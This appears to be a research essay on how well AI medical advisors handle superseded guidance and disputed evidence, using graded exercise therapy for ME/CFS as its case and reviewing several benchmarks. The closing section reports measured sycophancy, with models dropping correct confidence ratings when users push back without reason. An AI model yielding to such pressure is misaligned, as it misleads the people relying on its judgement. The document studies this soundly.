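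An AI advisor can check more of the arguments. Goldman separates claims that only specialists can assess from claims that outsiders can assess too. Anyone can confirm that PACE's recovery threshold for physical function was lower than its entry limit. It is much harder to judge whether a drop in a fatigue score reflects a real change in health. For such questions, Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish can mislead, which matters for a language model because it processes a great deal of confident prose. The test doesn't identify a clear winner in this dispute, since White's group and NICE's defenders have each answered the other at length.

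Few patients have time to trace which trials each guideline cites, but an advisor with access to the papers can do this and measure support for a consensus by counting trials instead of guidelines.

Credentials are easy to look up, but they reveal less about which side is right than they seem to. Goldman notes that established experts award them partly for accepting what the field regards as basic facts, so they tend to favor the view most experts already hold. Credentials also didn't distinguish the two sides in 2021, when NICE's committee disagreed with several royal colleges.

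Interests can be more revealing. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI advisor can report declared interests. But the PACE team had its own trial to defend, and many of its critics had campaigned against GET for years, so interests give no simple reason to prefer one side. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline is even harder for outsiders to detect, because the people who could vouch for an expert share it.

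Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the day, even without knowing how to calculate it. Medicine offers fewer clean tests. A patient who improves after GET may not have improved because of it, since 45% of PACE patients who received only specialist care also improved by the published measure. Written forecasts are more useful, and an AI advisor can search for them. The PACE investigators predicted in their protocol that half of GET patients would improve, but only about a fifth did by the measure they had set. One missed forecast is too little to establish a track record, but an advisor should look for such evidence on both sides.

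*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that novices can't reliably settle disputes between experts. The GET case gives that argument some support. In the years after the PACE trial, more experts, with stronger credentials, supported the treatment, but some of the arguments that could be checked favoured the critics, and both sides had interests that could have biased them. An advisor that carefully applied every test would have found reasons for doubt but would not have learned which side was right.

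### Warning signs before the reversal

The critics of GET pointed to five weaknesses that outsiders could see long before 2021.

| Warning sign | When it was visible for GET | Evidence that it predicts reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know their treatment and rate their own results | 2007, in the PACE protocol | It may inflate benefits, but no demonstrated link to reversal |
| Researchers depart from their protocol | 2011, when the PACE paper appeared | None found |
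| Researchers withhold data | After 2011, as the university refused requests | None found |
| The study population differs from the patients who will get the treatment | 2007, in the PACE entry criteria | None found for this sign alone |
| Researchers record harms poorly | 2011, in Kindlon's review, though PACE did better than most | None found |

The last column has gaps partly because of what researchers chose to record. Herrera-Perez and colleagues noted each reversal's medical specialty, type of treatment, country income and funding, but not whether the earlier evidence had any of these faults. Even a list of the faults in overturned practices would not show which ones predict reversal, because the same faults might be just as common in practices that survived. For example, 80% of the treatments in both groups might have relied on unblinded trials. To find out, researchers would have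 to take a set of old recommendations, record the warning signs without knowing which recommendations were later overturned, and then compare the overturned ones with the rest.

The closest thing to such a test is a study by Neuman and colleagues, which compared recommendations by the overall strength of their evidence. Guideline bodies retained 90.5% of recommendations backed by several randomised trials, 81% of those backed by one trial or by observational studies, and 74% of those backed by opinion. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, recommendations without several randomised trials behind them had a little over three times the odds of being weakened, reversed or dropped.

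That is a real signal, but it would have been misleading for GET, which had several randomised trials in its favour. Having several trials may be a better guarantee in cardiology, where trials often count deaths and heart attacks, than in a field where patients rate their own fatigue.

GRADE takes several of these faults into account, but a version of it was only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimated effects would hold up as new studies appeared. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015) tested this version on 160 bodies of evidence. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates with low grades held up more often than expected, and estimates with high grades less often. Researchers also agreed only moderately on which grade to give.

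Unblinded trials and self-rated outcomes are imperfect warning signs of reversal. Two liver guidelines recommended the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis after a double-blind trial found that it reduced deaths, but later trials found no survival benefit and both guideline bodies withdrew their support. Patients who receive CBT for insomnia know they are getting it, yet a 2012 review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite found moderate-grade evidence that it improved sleep more than common sleeping pills in the short term. Rejecting every treatment supported by an unblinded trial would mean rejecting nearly all talking therapies and physiotherapy.

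### What a warning sign is worth

Even without measured values, a calculation with assumed ones shows how far a warning sign should move an advisor. Suppose 10% of recommendations like the one in question will eventually be overturned, close to the 9% that Neuman and colleagues found weakened or reversed. The odds of being overturned are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of the recommendations that will fall show a certain warning sign, and 20% of those that will stand. The sign is three times as common among the failures, and this ratio multiplies the odds:

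1/9 × 3 = 3/9, or 1 to 3

The probability of being overturned rises from 10% to 25%, a large enough change that an advisor should express more doubt. But the recommendation is still three times as likely to be upheld as overturned. These assumptions are also generous, because they make the warning sign about twice as strong a predictor, measured by the odds ratio, as the lack of several trials was in cardiology.

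A treatment can be overturned because it does harm, but also because it proves useless or the evidence for it proves too weak. If we also assume that one in five overturned treatments is harmful, the sign raises the probability of harm from 2% to 5%. An advisor that told patients a recommended treatment would hurt them, based on one such sign, would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Several signs together can justify more doubt, but their effects can be multiplied only if the signs are independent. Five independent signs that each tripled the odds of reversal would multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243, and make reversal 96% likely. The signs in PACE partly overlapped because one team designed the trial, chose self-rated outcomes, changed the measures and held the data. If all five together multiplied the odds by six, the probability of reversal would be 40%. They would have to multiply the odds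 by more than nine to make reversal more likely than not.

The starting rate matters as much as the signs:

| Assumed rate of reversal | After a sign that triples the odds | After signs that multiply the odds by nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% |

An advisor that started from Prasad and colleagues' 40% reversal rate would expect most recommendations with a single warning sign to fail. It would also count the same doubt twice, since warning signs are often why researchers test a practice.

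The top row shows how an advisor can avoid being misled by mistaken dissenters. Someone who opposes a long-established vaccine can usually find a trial that recorded a side effect badly, and may be right about that trial. But if large studies in many countries have left only a 1% chance that the recommendation is wrong, the flaw raises that chance to about 3%. An advisor can admit the flaw and still recommend the vaccine.

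## What do language models do with medical advice that has been replaced?

Language models usually recognise that medical advice has changed, but their answers often reflect only part of the change. In an October 2026 test, the strongest of 14 models recognised 98.0% of guideline revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%, even though the researchers gave it the new guidance. Models that answer from memory also give outdated advice, and search tools don't reliably fix this because a search can return the old advice as easily as the new. Nobody appears to have systematically tested what chatbots tell people with ME/CFS about exercise, so the only evidence is a few reported answers.

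### Why old advice outlasts its withdrawal

Language models tend to learn a claim better the more often it appears in their training data, and old advice has had more time to spread. Suppose that 100 new texts repeat NICE's current advice on GET every year. The 2007 guideline was in place for 14 years, so 1,400 texts would recommend GET. Five years after the reversal, 500 would advise against it, and about 74% of the texts would still support the old advice. The two counts would not be equal until 2035.

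Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found a similar lag in a real corpus. They searched Dolma, the openly published text behind the model OLMo 2, for the titles of Cochrane reviews. The titles of newer reviews tended to appear less often. Most developers don't fully disclose their training text, so outsiders can't repeat the count for the most popular chatbots.

Part of the problem is that training stops at a certain date, known as the knowledge cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that accuracy fell gradually as the guidance got newer, without the sharp drop at the cutoff that we would expect if it were the only cause. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model on a different mix of text, and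 questions about recent medicine may also be harder.

My calculation about GET probably overstates the lag, because a model's answer doesn't depend only on how many texts support each view. Many of the later texts say outright that NICE withdrew its earlier advice, and a model can learn from that which advice is current.

### Answering from memory

Vladika and colleagues built a test called MedChangeQA from questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Cochrane's conclusion had changed on 512 of the 1,535 such questions. In 2011, for example, Cochrane reviewed long-term antibiotics for preventing urinary infections in children and said that better studies were needed. In 2019, it concluded that the drugs may help a little. The researchers asked eight models to judge, without looking anything up, whether the evidence supported each treatment, refuted it or was insufficient.

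The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. Six of the eight, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, matched the old conclusions better than the latest ones, though often by a small margin. Llama 3.3 was the clearest exception.

I think these figures show less than the consistent reliance on outdated knowledge that Vladika and colleagues describe. With three possible answers, random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time. The models' scores against the latest conclusions were also close to chance. The test therefore shows that these models, all released by January 2025, mostly failed to identify the current conclusions. Their explanations, which often cited reviews that were many years old, are better evidence that they had memorised outdated ones.

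MedChangeQA also treats Cochrane's latest conclusion as the right answer, which works for antibiotics but not for GET. Vladika and colleagues drew its questions from a larger set based on every Cochrane abstract up to January 2024, so the larger set should include the exercise review as amended in 2019. A model that followed NICE's 2021 guideline would probably be marked wrong.

Guan and colleagues tested models on guidelines instead of reviews. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a difference between two versions of a guideline from the same organisation. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. GPT-4o chose the current advice 45% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions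 and gave outdated advice on 8%. A patient asking about exercise is better off being told "I don't know" than being given a confident summary of the 2007 guideline.

When asked what earlier guidelines had said, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. For a smaller set of guidelines, Guan and colleagues also asked whether a statement matched the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. The correct answers are "yes" for the old advice until the year of the change and "no" afterwards, with the reverse for the new advice. GPT-5 produced that pattern, with the change in about the right year, in only 4% of cases. In 78%, its answers fluctuated from year to year.

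A model's ability to date medical advice matters even to people who only want current advice. Someone with a hospital leaflet from 2015 may ask a chatbot why the leaflet recommends GET when the chatbot doesn't. A good answer would explain that the leaflet predates NICE's change of advice. A model that can't date the two recommendations can't explain why they conflict, and the patient may trust the leaflet because it came from a hospital.

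### When a search returns the wrong document

Retrieval, the obvious remedy for outdated advice, had mixed results in TempoMed-Bench. Guan and colleagues tested two models with two sets of search tools. On current advice, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with one set and 76.6% with the other. GPT-4.1's score changed by about one point in either direction. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined closely, the tools found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model still answered wrongly. They attribute the error to the conflict between the sources.

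Anyone who searches for advice on exercise and ME/CFS will run into such a conflict. Vladika and colleagues recommend ranking retrieved documents by how recent they are and by the quality of the source. That is sensible in general, but with three documents that a search on GET could easily return, newest first, the ranking would look like this:

| Document | Date | Position on graded exercise | What the date hides |
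|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's exercise review | December 2024 | It "probably" reduces fatigue | The search for studies ended in May 2014 |
| RACGP page | April 2024 | Recommended | It still describes the Cochrane update as under way |
| NICE guideline | October 2021 | Do not offer it | It replaced the 2007 advice |

If the newest documents are ranked first, Cochrane's reissue of an unchanged review puts the oldest evidence at the top. Ranking by source quality wouldn't correct this, because Cochrane has an excellent reputation for systematic reviews. A system that read only the first two documents would conclude that experts agree on graded exercise.

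*Effectiveness and safety of exercise therapy in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis*, a newer meta-analysis from November 2025, could make the ranking even more lopsided. Its introduction presents exercise therapy as an easily implemented option for an illness that drugs rarely cure, but also says that even minimal exertion can make patients worse. A retrieval system that passes on only a short extract could give the model either statement without the other.

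A better system would record the date of a review's last search for studies as well as its publication date, because the search date is a better guide to how current the evidence is. For a guideline, it would record which country the guideline covers and whether the issuing body has replaced it. With those details, a model could tell a patient in England that NICE's advice is the current national guidance, and that Cochrane's review, which is more favourable to exercise therapy, relies on older evidence despite its newer date.

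Developers also shape the answer by deciding what the system may search. Duvall's *ME/CFS Research Chatbot* describes a tool for patients that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and uses only abstracts that mention the illness by name. This excludes the blogs that general chatbots learn from. But abstracts give a trial's main results and omit most of the detail, so such a tool could report PACE's recovery rates without access to the protocol's stricter definition of recovery.

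### Handing the model the new guidance

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when it is given the right guideline, as it would be if retrieval worked perfectly. They built ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions, from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench. They used GPT-5 to extract individual changes in advice and then to check each one against both versions of the guideline.

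The study had three conditions. In the first, the model received only the clinical topic and had to give current advice from memory. In the second, it also received the old recommendation and its date. In the third, it received the old recommendation, evidence from the new guideline, and both dates, and was told to update the old advice. The comparison of 14 models used the third condition, which is the easiest.

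GPT-5 then graded each answer on whether it reflected the change, was clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and included every clinically important part of the revision. For GET, a chatbot might write that NICE no longer recommends the treatment and then suggest a daily walk that gets 10% longer each week. This answer would reflect the change but keep the old advice. Another answer might correctly rule out fixed increases but omit that a specialist physiotherapist should oversee any exercise programme, which would make it incomplete without contradicting the guideline.

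These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

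Every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, and between 26 and 37 points for the 11 models whose weights are public. Larger versions of the same model usually gave better answers, but none narrowed the gap by a statistically significant amount.

I think the middle column matters most for patients. About one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations conflicted with guidance it had just received. Full incorporation is a stricter standard, and an answer can fail it through a harmless omission. Two surgeons checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong, and the other 83 left something out without contradicting the new advice. The surgeons were somewhat stricter than GPT-5, judging 52% of the 300 answers complete, while GPT-5 judged 57% complete.

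Zeng and colleagues broke the results down by type of change only for Qwen3-4B, a small model that they ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode. It did worst when one recommendation had replaced another. It recognised 94.5% of those changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% when a guideline had simply removed a recommendation. This contrast is uncertain because there were only about 75 changes of each type, and the differences across all 12 types could be due to chance (p = .068). If it holds up, models may find the change in advice on GET harder to incorporate than a simple removal, because NICE replaced GET with energy management.

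Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about recommendations whose strength or certainty had changed, compared with 3.0% for newly added recommendations. After adjustment for other differences, such as length, the odds were 4.4 times as high. Part of that gap exists because a new recommendation has little old advice to keep. A chatbot could make this kind of error with the RACGP's page by correctly quoting its recommendation of graded exercise but attaching the grade it had before 2024.

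The odds that a model fully incorporated a recommendation also roughly halved for each standard deviation of extra length. NICE's current advice on exercise is long and has many conditions, and a summary can easily omit the one that matters to a particular patient.

Telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority helped only a little. The share of its answers that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference well within chance. So the model failed more often by leaving out a qualification, or by getting the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients wrong, than by keeping to the old advice. Zeng and colleagues didn't try the instruction on the stronger models, which may respond differently.

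All of these figures come from favourable conditions. The models had the relevant evidence and information showing that a revision existed and which version was newer. A chatbot talking to a patient first has to find the guideline, identify that it replaced an earlier one and work out which country's advice applies. It can fail at any of these steps before the errors in ChronoEvo arise.

### Training the new advice in

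Developers can also retrain a model on the new advice. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied how best to do this in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, using cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) in the United States. They showed Qwen3-4B current recommendations and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two recommendations differed. They turned these disagreements into training questions in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each format.

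The most successful format was the extended matching question, which medical exams also use. It describes several similar patients and gives one list of answers, and the model has to match each patient to the right answer. A question about exercise might describe one patient with ME/CFS and another with chronic primary pain, for whom NICE does recommend exercise. A model that had only learned "avoid exercise" would get the second patient wrong.

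Huang and colleagues compared this training with retrieval and with knowledge editing, which changes selected facts inside a model without fully retraining it. They had the models determine the stage of 1,992 cancers by current standards. They also scored the models on a broad range of tasks from real conversations with clinicians, to check that the update hadn't damaged their other medical abilities.

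| Update method | Cancer staging | Clinicians' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training on the other three formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval, two versions | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, two versions | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

One of the editing methods nearly matched the best training method on cancer staging, but it cut the score on clinicians' tasks by more than half, so fixing a few facts can make a medical model worse overall. Even the best method left more than a third of the staging answers wrong. The retrieval results are also discouraging, though they come from one small model, and larger models may make better use of the retrieved text.

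The same experiments showed that an outdated test can give a model a lower score after the model improves. Huang and colleagues tested their updated models on MedGUIDE, an earlier set of questions based on NCCN guidelines. For liver cancer, where the guidance hadn't changed, training on matching questions raised the score from 63.1% to 82.1%. For a common type of lung cancer, where they say the answer key is largely outdated, the score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Yet the same training improved the model's staging of that cancer by current standards, from 44.8% to 58.4%.

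An outdated answer key probably explains the fall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored above 80% on the same lung cancer questions. Either those models still hold much of the old advice, or the key is less outdated than Huang and colleagues believe. For GET, "do not offer graded exercise" would be a wrong answer on a medical exam written in 2015, and a developer who used that exam to choose between two models could pick the one with the older advice.

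Retraining also requires someone to decide which advice counts as current. That is simple when one organisation revises its own guideline, but NICE and the RACGP disagree on GET. A model trained to give NICE's answer would contradict the RACGP, and a patient in Australia would have no way of knowing that a developer had made that choice.

### What chatbots have told people with ME/CFS

The New York Times' *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026) describes how women with complex chronic illnesses turn to chatbots, often after years without a diagnosis or relief. One is Deborah Holcomb, a 62-year-old former engineer with ME/CFS who can move around for about 30 minutes a day. She was alarmed when ChatGPT suggested "regular exercise", according to a passage Jaybee00 quoted in *Using AI tools for medical questions, as a patient* on the patient forum Science for ME. She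 still finds chatbots invaluable for spotting patterns in symptoms, but doesn't make major changes without asking a doctor.

That answer may not have come from the old guideline, since regular exercise is standard advice for almost everyone and a chatbot could have suggested it without drawing on anything about GET. The quoted passage doesn't include Holcomb's question or identify the version of ChatGPT. Whatever its source, the suggestion conflicts with NICE's current guideline.

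Holcomb added that some doctors say the same thing. *An Audit of UK Hospital Doctors’ Knowledge and Experience of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis* (2021) found that 98% of participating doctors thought GET was a suitable treatment. NICE's 2007 guideline was in force until October 2021, so many of them may have been repeating official advice. Doctors also need time to learn that guidance has changed, which makes a chatbot's similar error look less unusual.

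Holcomb also pointed out that chatbots learn from pseudoscientific ideas that circulate among desperate patients. Giving more weight to patients' websites would therefore fix some errors but add others. For example, a model might stop suggesting regular exercise and start suggesting an unproven supplement.

The wording of a question may also affect the answer. In *OpenAi's new ChatGPT*, another discussion on the forum, a member asked ChatGPT whether the psychiatrist Simon Wessely, known for psychological explanations of the illness, or his critics were right. When the question used the name "CFS", ChatGPT answered that both sides had merit. With "ME/CFS", it answered that the critics were largely right and mentioned that GET could harm patients. The member reported the same tendency with other questions.

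This may be because older papers tend to use "CFS" and newer ones "ME/CFS", so the name could steer a model towards text from one period or the other. A patient who copied the name from an old hospital letter might then get older advice without knowing why.

But two answers can't establish this, because chatbots vary their answers even when the question stays the same. If ChatGPT sided with the critics half the time whatever the name, a single pair of questions would produce this result one time in four. Another member tried the question several times on Claude, and the answers varied a good deal but showed no clear link to the name. The question was also about a person's views, and a model might answer differently when asked whether to exercise.

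The details patients leave out could matter more than which name they use. The forum discussion that Jaybee00 started also quotes a BBC report on a University of Oxford study, in which chatbots were 95% accurate when researchers gave them a complete description of a medical problem. Accuracy fell to 35% when 1,300 people discussed such problems with chatbots themselves. A person who says they are always tired, but doesn't mention crashing two days after a walk, gives a chatbot little evidence that exercise could be harmful.

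### A test that would answer the question

Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots in one test were "highly problematic". General tests of health advice like this one don't show how chatbots would handle a treatment that one national body has dropped and another still recommends.

A useful test for ME/CFS could ask a chatbot, "Should I gradually increase my exercise?" Researchers would vary the name of the illness (ME, CFS, CFS/ME or ME/CFS), the country (England, Australia or none) and whether the patient mentions post-exertional malaise, making 24 versions. Asking each version 20 times would give 480 answers, or 120 for each name. That is enough to compare two names, since an 80% chance of detecting a real shift from 40% to 60% in the share recommending GET requires about 95 answers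 for each. Researchers should also vary the phrasing so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

They would then repeat the test and compare three groups of answers. The model would give the first from memory, the second after a search, and the third with both the NICE guideline and Cochrane's 2024 version attached. If it did well only with the documents attached, the developer should improve the search. If it did badly even with them, better search wouldn't be enough.

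The scoring should depend on the country and the date. For England, *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline* supplies the core of a reference answer, which is that the guideline removed GET as a treatment. A full answer would add that a specialist team can still supervise a flexible programme for patients who want one. For Australia, the chatbot should report that the RACGP still recommends graded exercise but has lowered the grade of that recommendation. Graders should record separately whether an answer mentions the change and whether its practical advice is consistent with the change, since ChronoEvo shows that models can mention a change correctly and still give inconsistent advice.

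The test also needs questions where warning against exercise would be a mistake, such as questions about people with chronic primary pain or people who are merely unfit. Otherwise, a chatbot could get a perfect score by warning every patient against exercise. Researchers should also mark down any answer that says trials have proved GET harmful to most patients.

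## Can models tell strong evidence from weak, and a sound objection from a bad one?

Models can do this only partly. When 24 models read the same studies as expert reviewers, the best matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time, and the models did worst where the evidence was uncertain. Models also often change or soften an answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether a good objection moves a model more than a bad one. An AI advisor would need to distinguish the two to respond well both to a patient who says exercise made her collapse and to a user who says vaccines cause autism.

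### Grading a claim by its wording

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 models could grade the evidence behind short medical claims. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 741 came from two US expert panels and from the list of medical reversals. The other 19,870 each reported a finding from a single trial. An automated database had scored those trials for risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh labelled the evidence from trials in the best band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the worst "very low".

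The models saw only the claim and had to rate its evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its grades had almost no correlation with the assigned ones. But the task was close to impossible, because even an expert couldn't tell from "the treatment reduced fatigue" alone whether the trial was good. We can infer little from this result about what a model could do with the full report, but it does show that many models will give a grade when they have almost nothing to base it on.

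Tayebi Arasteh then checked whether the models held more information than their answers showed. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights on one set of claims and tested the probes on another, getting a median AUROC of 71.8. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the probe gives a higher score to a claim with a certain grade than to a claim without it. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect probe gives 100. The typical probe picked the exact grade for 47% of claims, well above 22% but slightly below the 49% that answering "low" every time would have scored.

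Most of what the probes detected was vocabulary. A program that only counted words and word fragments beat them, with an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the models' internal numbers to it didn't help. The sources differ in style, so certain words reveal where a claim came from and therefore its likely grade. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two grading systems and tested them on a third, the score fell to 52.0, about chance. Vocabulary doesn't help with GET, because the claim "graded exercise reduces fatigue" is worded the same whether or not the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

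All 22 models had public weights, so the study didn't cover closed models such as GPT and Claude, which many patients use. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Weighing results one at a time

Two strong closed models did better on a different task. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. The models then estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones with an AUROC of 75, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.

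Their probabilities were much less useful than their rankings. Half of the hypotheses were true, and neither model had a significantly smaller average error than a forecaster who always answered 50%. The models tended to set their probabilities too low. They also changed their estimates by more than new results justified, and the order of the results affected their conclusions.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. One version reached an AUROC of 82, ahead of both closed models. When they excluded one area of biology from the training, the model still gave sensible probabilities in that area but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Training can apparently teach a model how confident to be in general, but judging which evidence matters also requires knowledge of the field.

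These experiments relied on standard laboratory methods and large genetic studies, so the models had to judge how strong and how relevant a result was. They didn't have to notice that patients had rated their own recovery or that a researcher had lowered a threshold. A model could do well at the laboratory task and still miss the flaws in PACE.

### Reading the same trials as the reviewers

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task closer to the GET problem in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*. They gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies behind each answer, as full papers or abstracts. The models had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data to tell.

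DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models were most accurate when the treatment had a clear effect and least accurate when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. They tended to pick a definite answer that looked plausible. Polzak and colleagues also prompted models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence, but the weakness remained. Medical fine-tuning (extra training on medical text) usually lowered the scores. Newer models would probably do better overall, but they wouldn't necessarily be more sceptical.

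Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. They take this as a sign that models can't look past what individual studies report. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, for two reasons. First, they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the review's answer from that study alone, so the measure partly compares the model with itself. Second, a review can properly reach a conclusion that none of its studies reached. For example, four small trials may each be too imprecise to show a benefit that appears when reviewers pool them, and a model that missed the benefit would have made a statistical mistake rather than shown too little scepticism.

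Like the MedChangeQA test, this benchmark treats Cochrane's conclusion as correct. That would be unfair on a question such as exercise for ME/CFS, where NICE disagrees with Cochrane, because agreement with reviewers is a good test of judgement only when competent reviewers agree with one another.

### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, used the same material to test whether models would question plainly false evidence. In 203 of the questions and their trial reports, they replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They put the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

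The models quite often answered "uncertain" without the trial reports, but when given the reports they mostly gave the answer that would have been right for the real treatment. Even when the prompt told the models to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. In some conditions, up to 80% of the answers about toxic substances showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem. In one small model, a probe classified "toaster" as a medical treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports.

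The models' answers were partly defensible. The questions began with "Given these studies", so a literal answer would report what the studies found, and Mo and colleagues don't argue that models should always distrust the documents they receive. The experiment also left the trials' methods unchanged, so it added no design flaws for a model to find. It tested whether common sense can override a document. A patient who pastes in the abstract of the PACE recovery paper and asks what it shows will probably get the 22% recovery rate without a warning, but that is a guess from a cruder test, and the model's training data may also have included criticism of PACE.

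Models already have difficulty applying new guidance that contradicts their training, and a model that relied less on documents in general would keep giving advice that has since been replaced for longer. A model needs a specific reason to discount a document, such as a flaw in the study or a conflict with much stronger evidence.

### Checking a paper against its plan

Some faults take less judgement to find. Anyone who compares PACE's plan with its published results can see that the published recovery threshold for physical function was lower than the planned one. But in a survey of reviewers for medical journals, cited in *RegCheck* (2026), only 34.3% had examined a trial's registry entry in the past two years. The RegCheck tool uses language models to help compare a study's registration with the published paper.

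The models in two recent tests would have been unreliable at this kind of work. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) compared models with human experts at checking 150 published trials against CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should include. The models couldn't reliably detect missing items or flaws in method. GPT-4o scored 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Even perfect detection wouldn't establish that a trial was sound, because researchers can clearly report that they changed its outcomes and still have had a poor reason for doing so.

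Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested one step in detecting outcome switching. They gave small open models pairs of short phrases, one naming a trial's planned main outcome and the other a reported outcome, and asked whether the two matched. For example, "pain severity and knee range of motion" did not match "pain". A vote among three models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, compared with 79% for always answering "different". Older models trained specifically for the task have done better, though on an easier version of the data.

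The errors would matter more in practice than the 90% suggests. Based on the published figures, the vote caught about 93% of the mismatches but also flagged about 21% of the pairs that matched. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials had switched their main outcome. The system would correctly flag 93 of them and wrongly flag about 186 of the other 900, so two out of three flags would be wrong. It could still help choose which trials a person should check, but it would be a poor basis for telling a patient that researchers had switched their main outcome.

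PACE would probably have passed this test anyway, because its questionnaires stayed the same while the scoring and thresholds changed. To find the change, a model would have to fetch the protocol, extract the definition of success and compare its numbers with those in the published paper. PACE is also too famous to be a fair test of that skill, because a model could repeat the critics' complaint from memory. Little-known trials would work better, as would copies of real papers with a threshold altered for the test.

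### When the user says the evidence is weak

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user without a good reason. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models were given 770 claims from US government climate assessments and had to pick the confidence level the assessments gave each one (very high, high, medium or low). In some conditions the user pushed for a wrong level by stating a belief, expressing doubt or claiming that researchers disagreed.

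With only the claim to go on and no pressure, Mistral-7B was right 53% of the time. When the user added that several researchers thought the evidence was limited, its accuracy fell to 4%. The table shows what happened under the same pressure as the models received more of the assessment's text:

| Model | Claim only | Plus the evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus reasons for the confidence level |
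|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |

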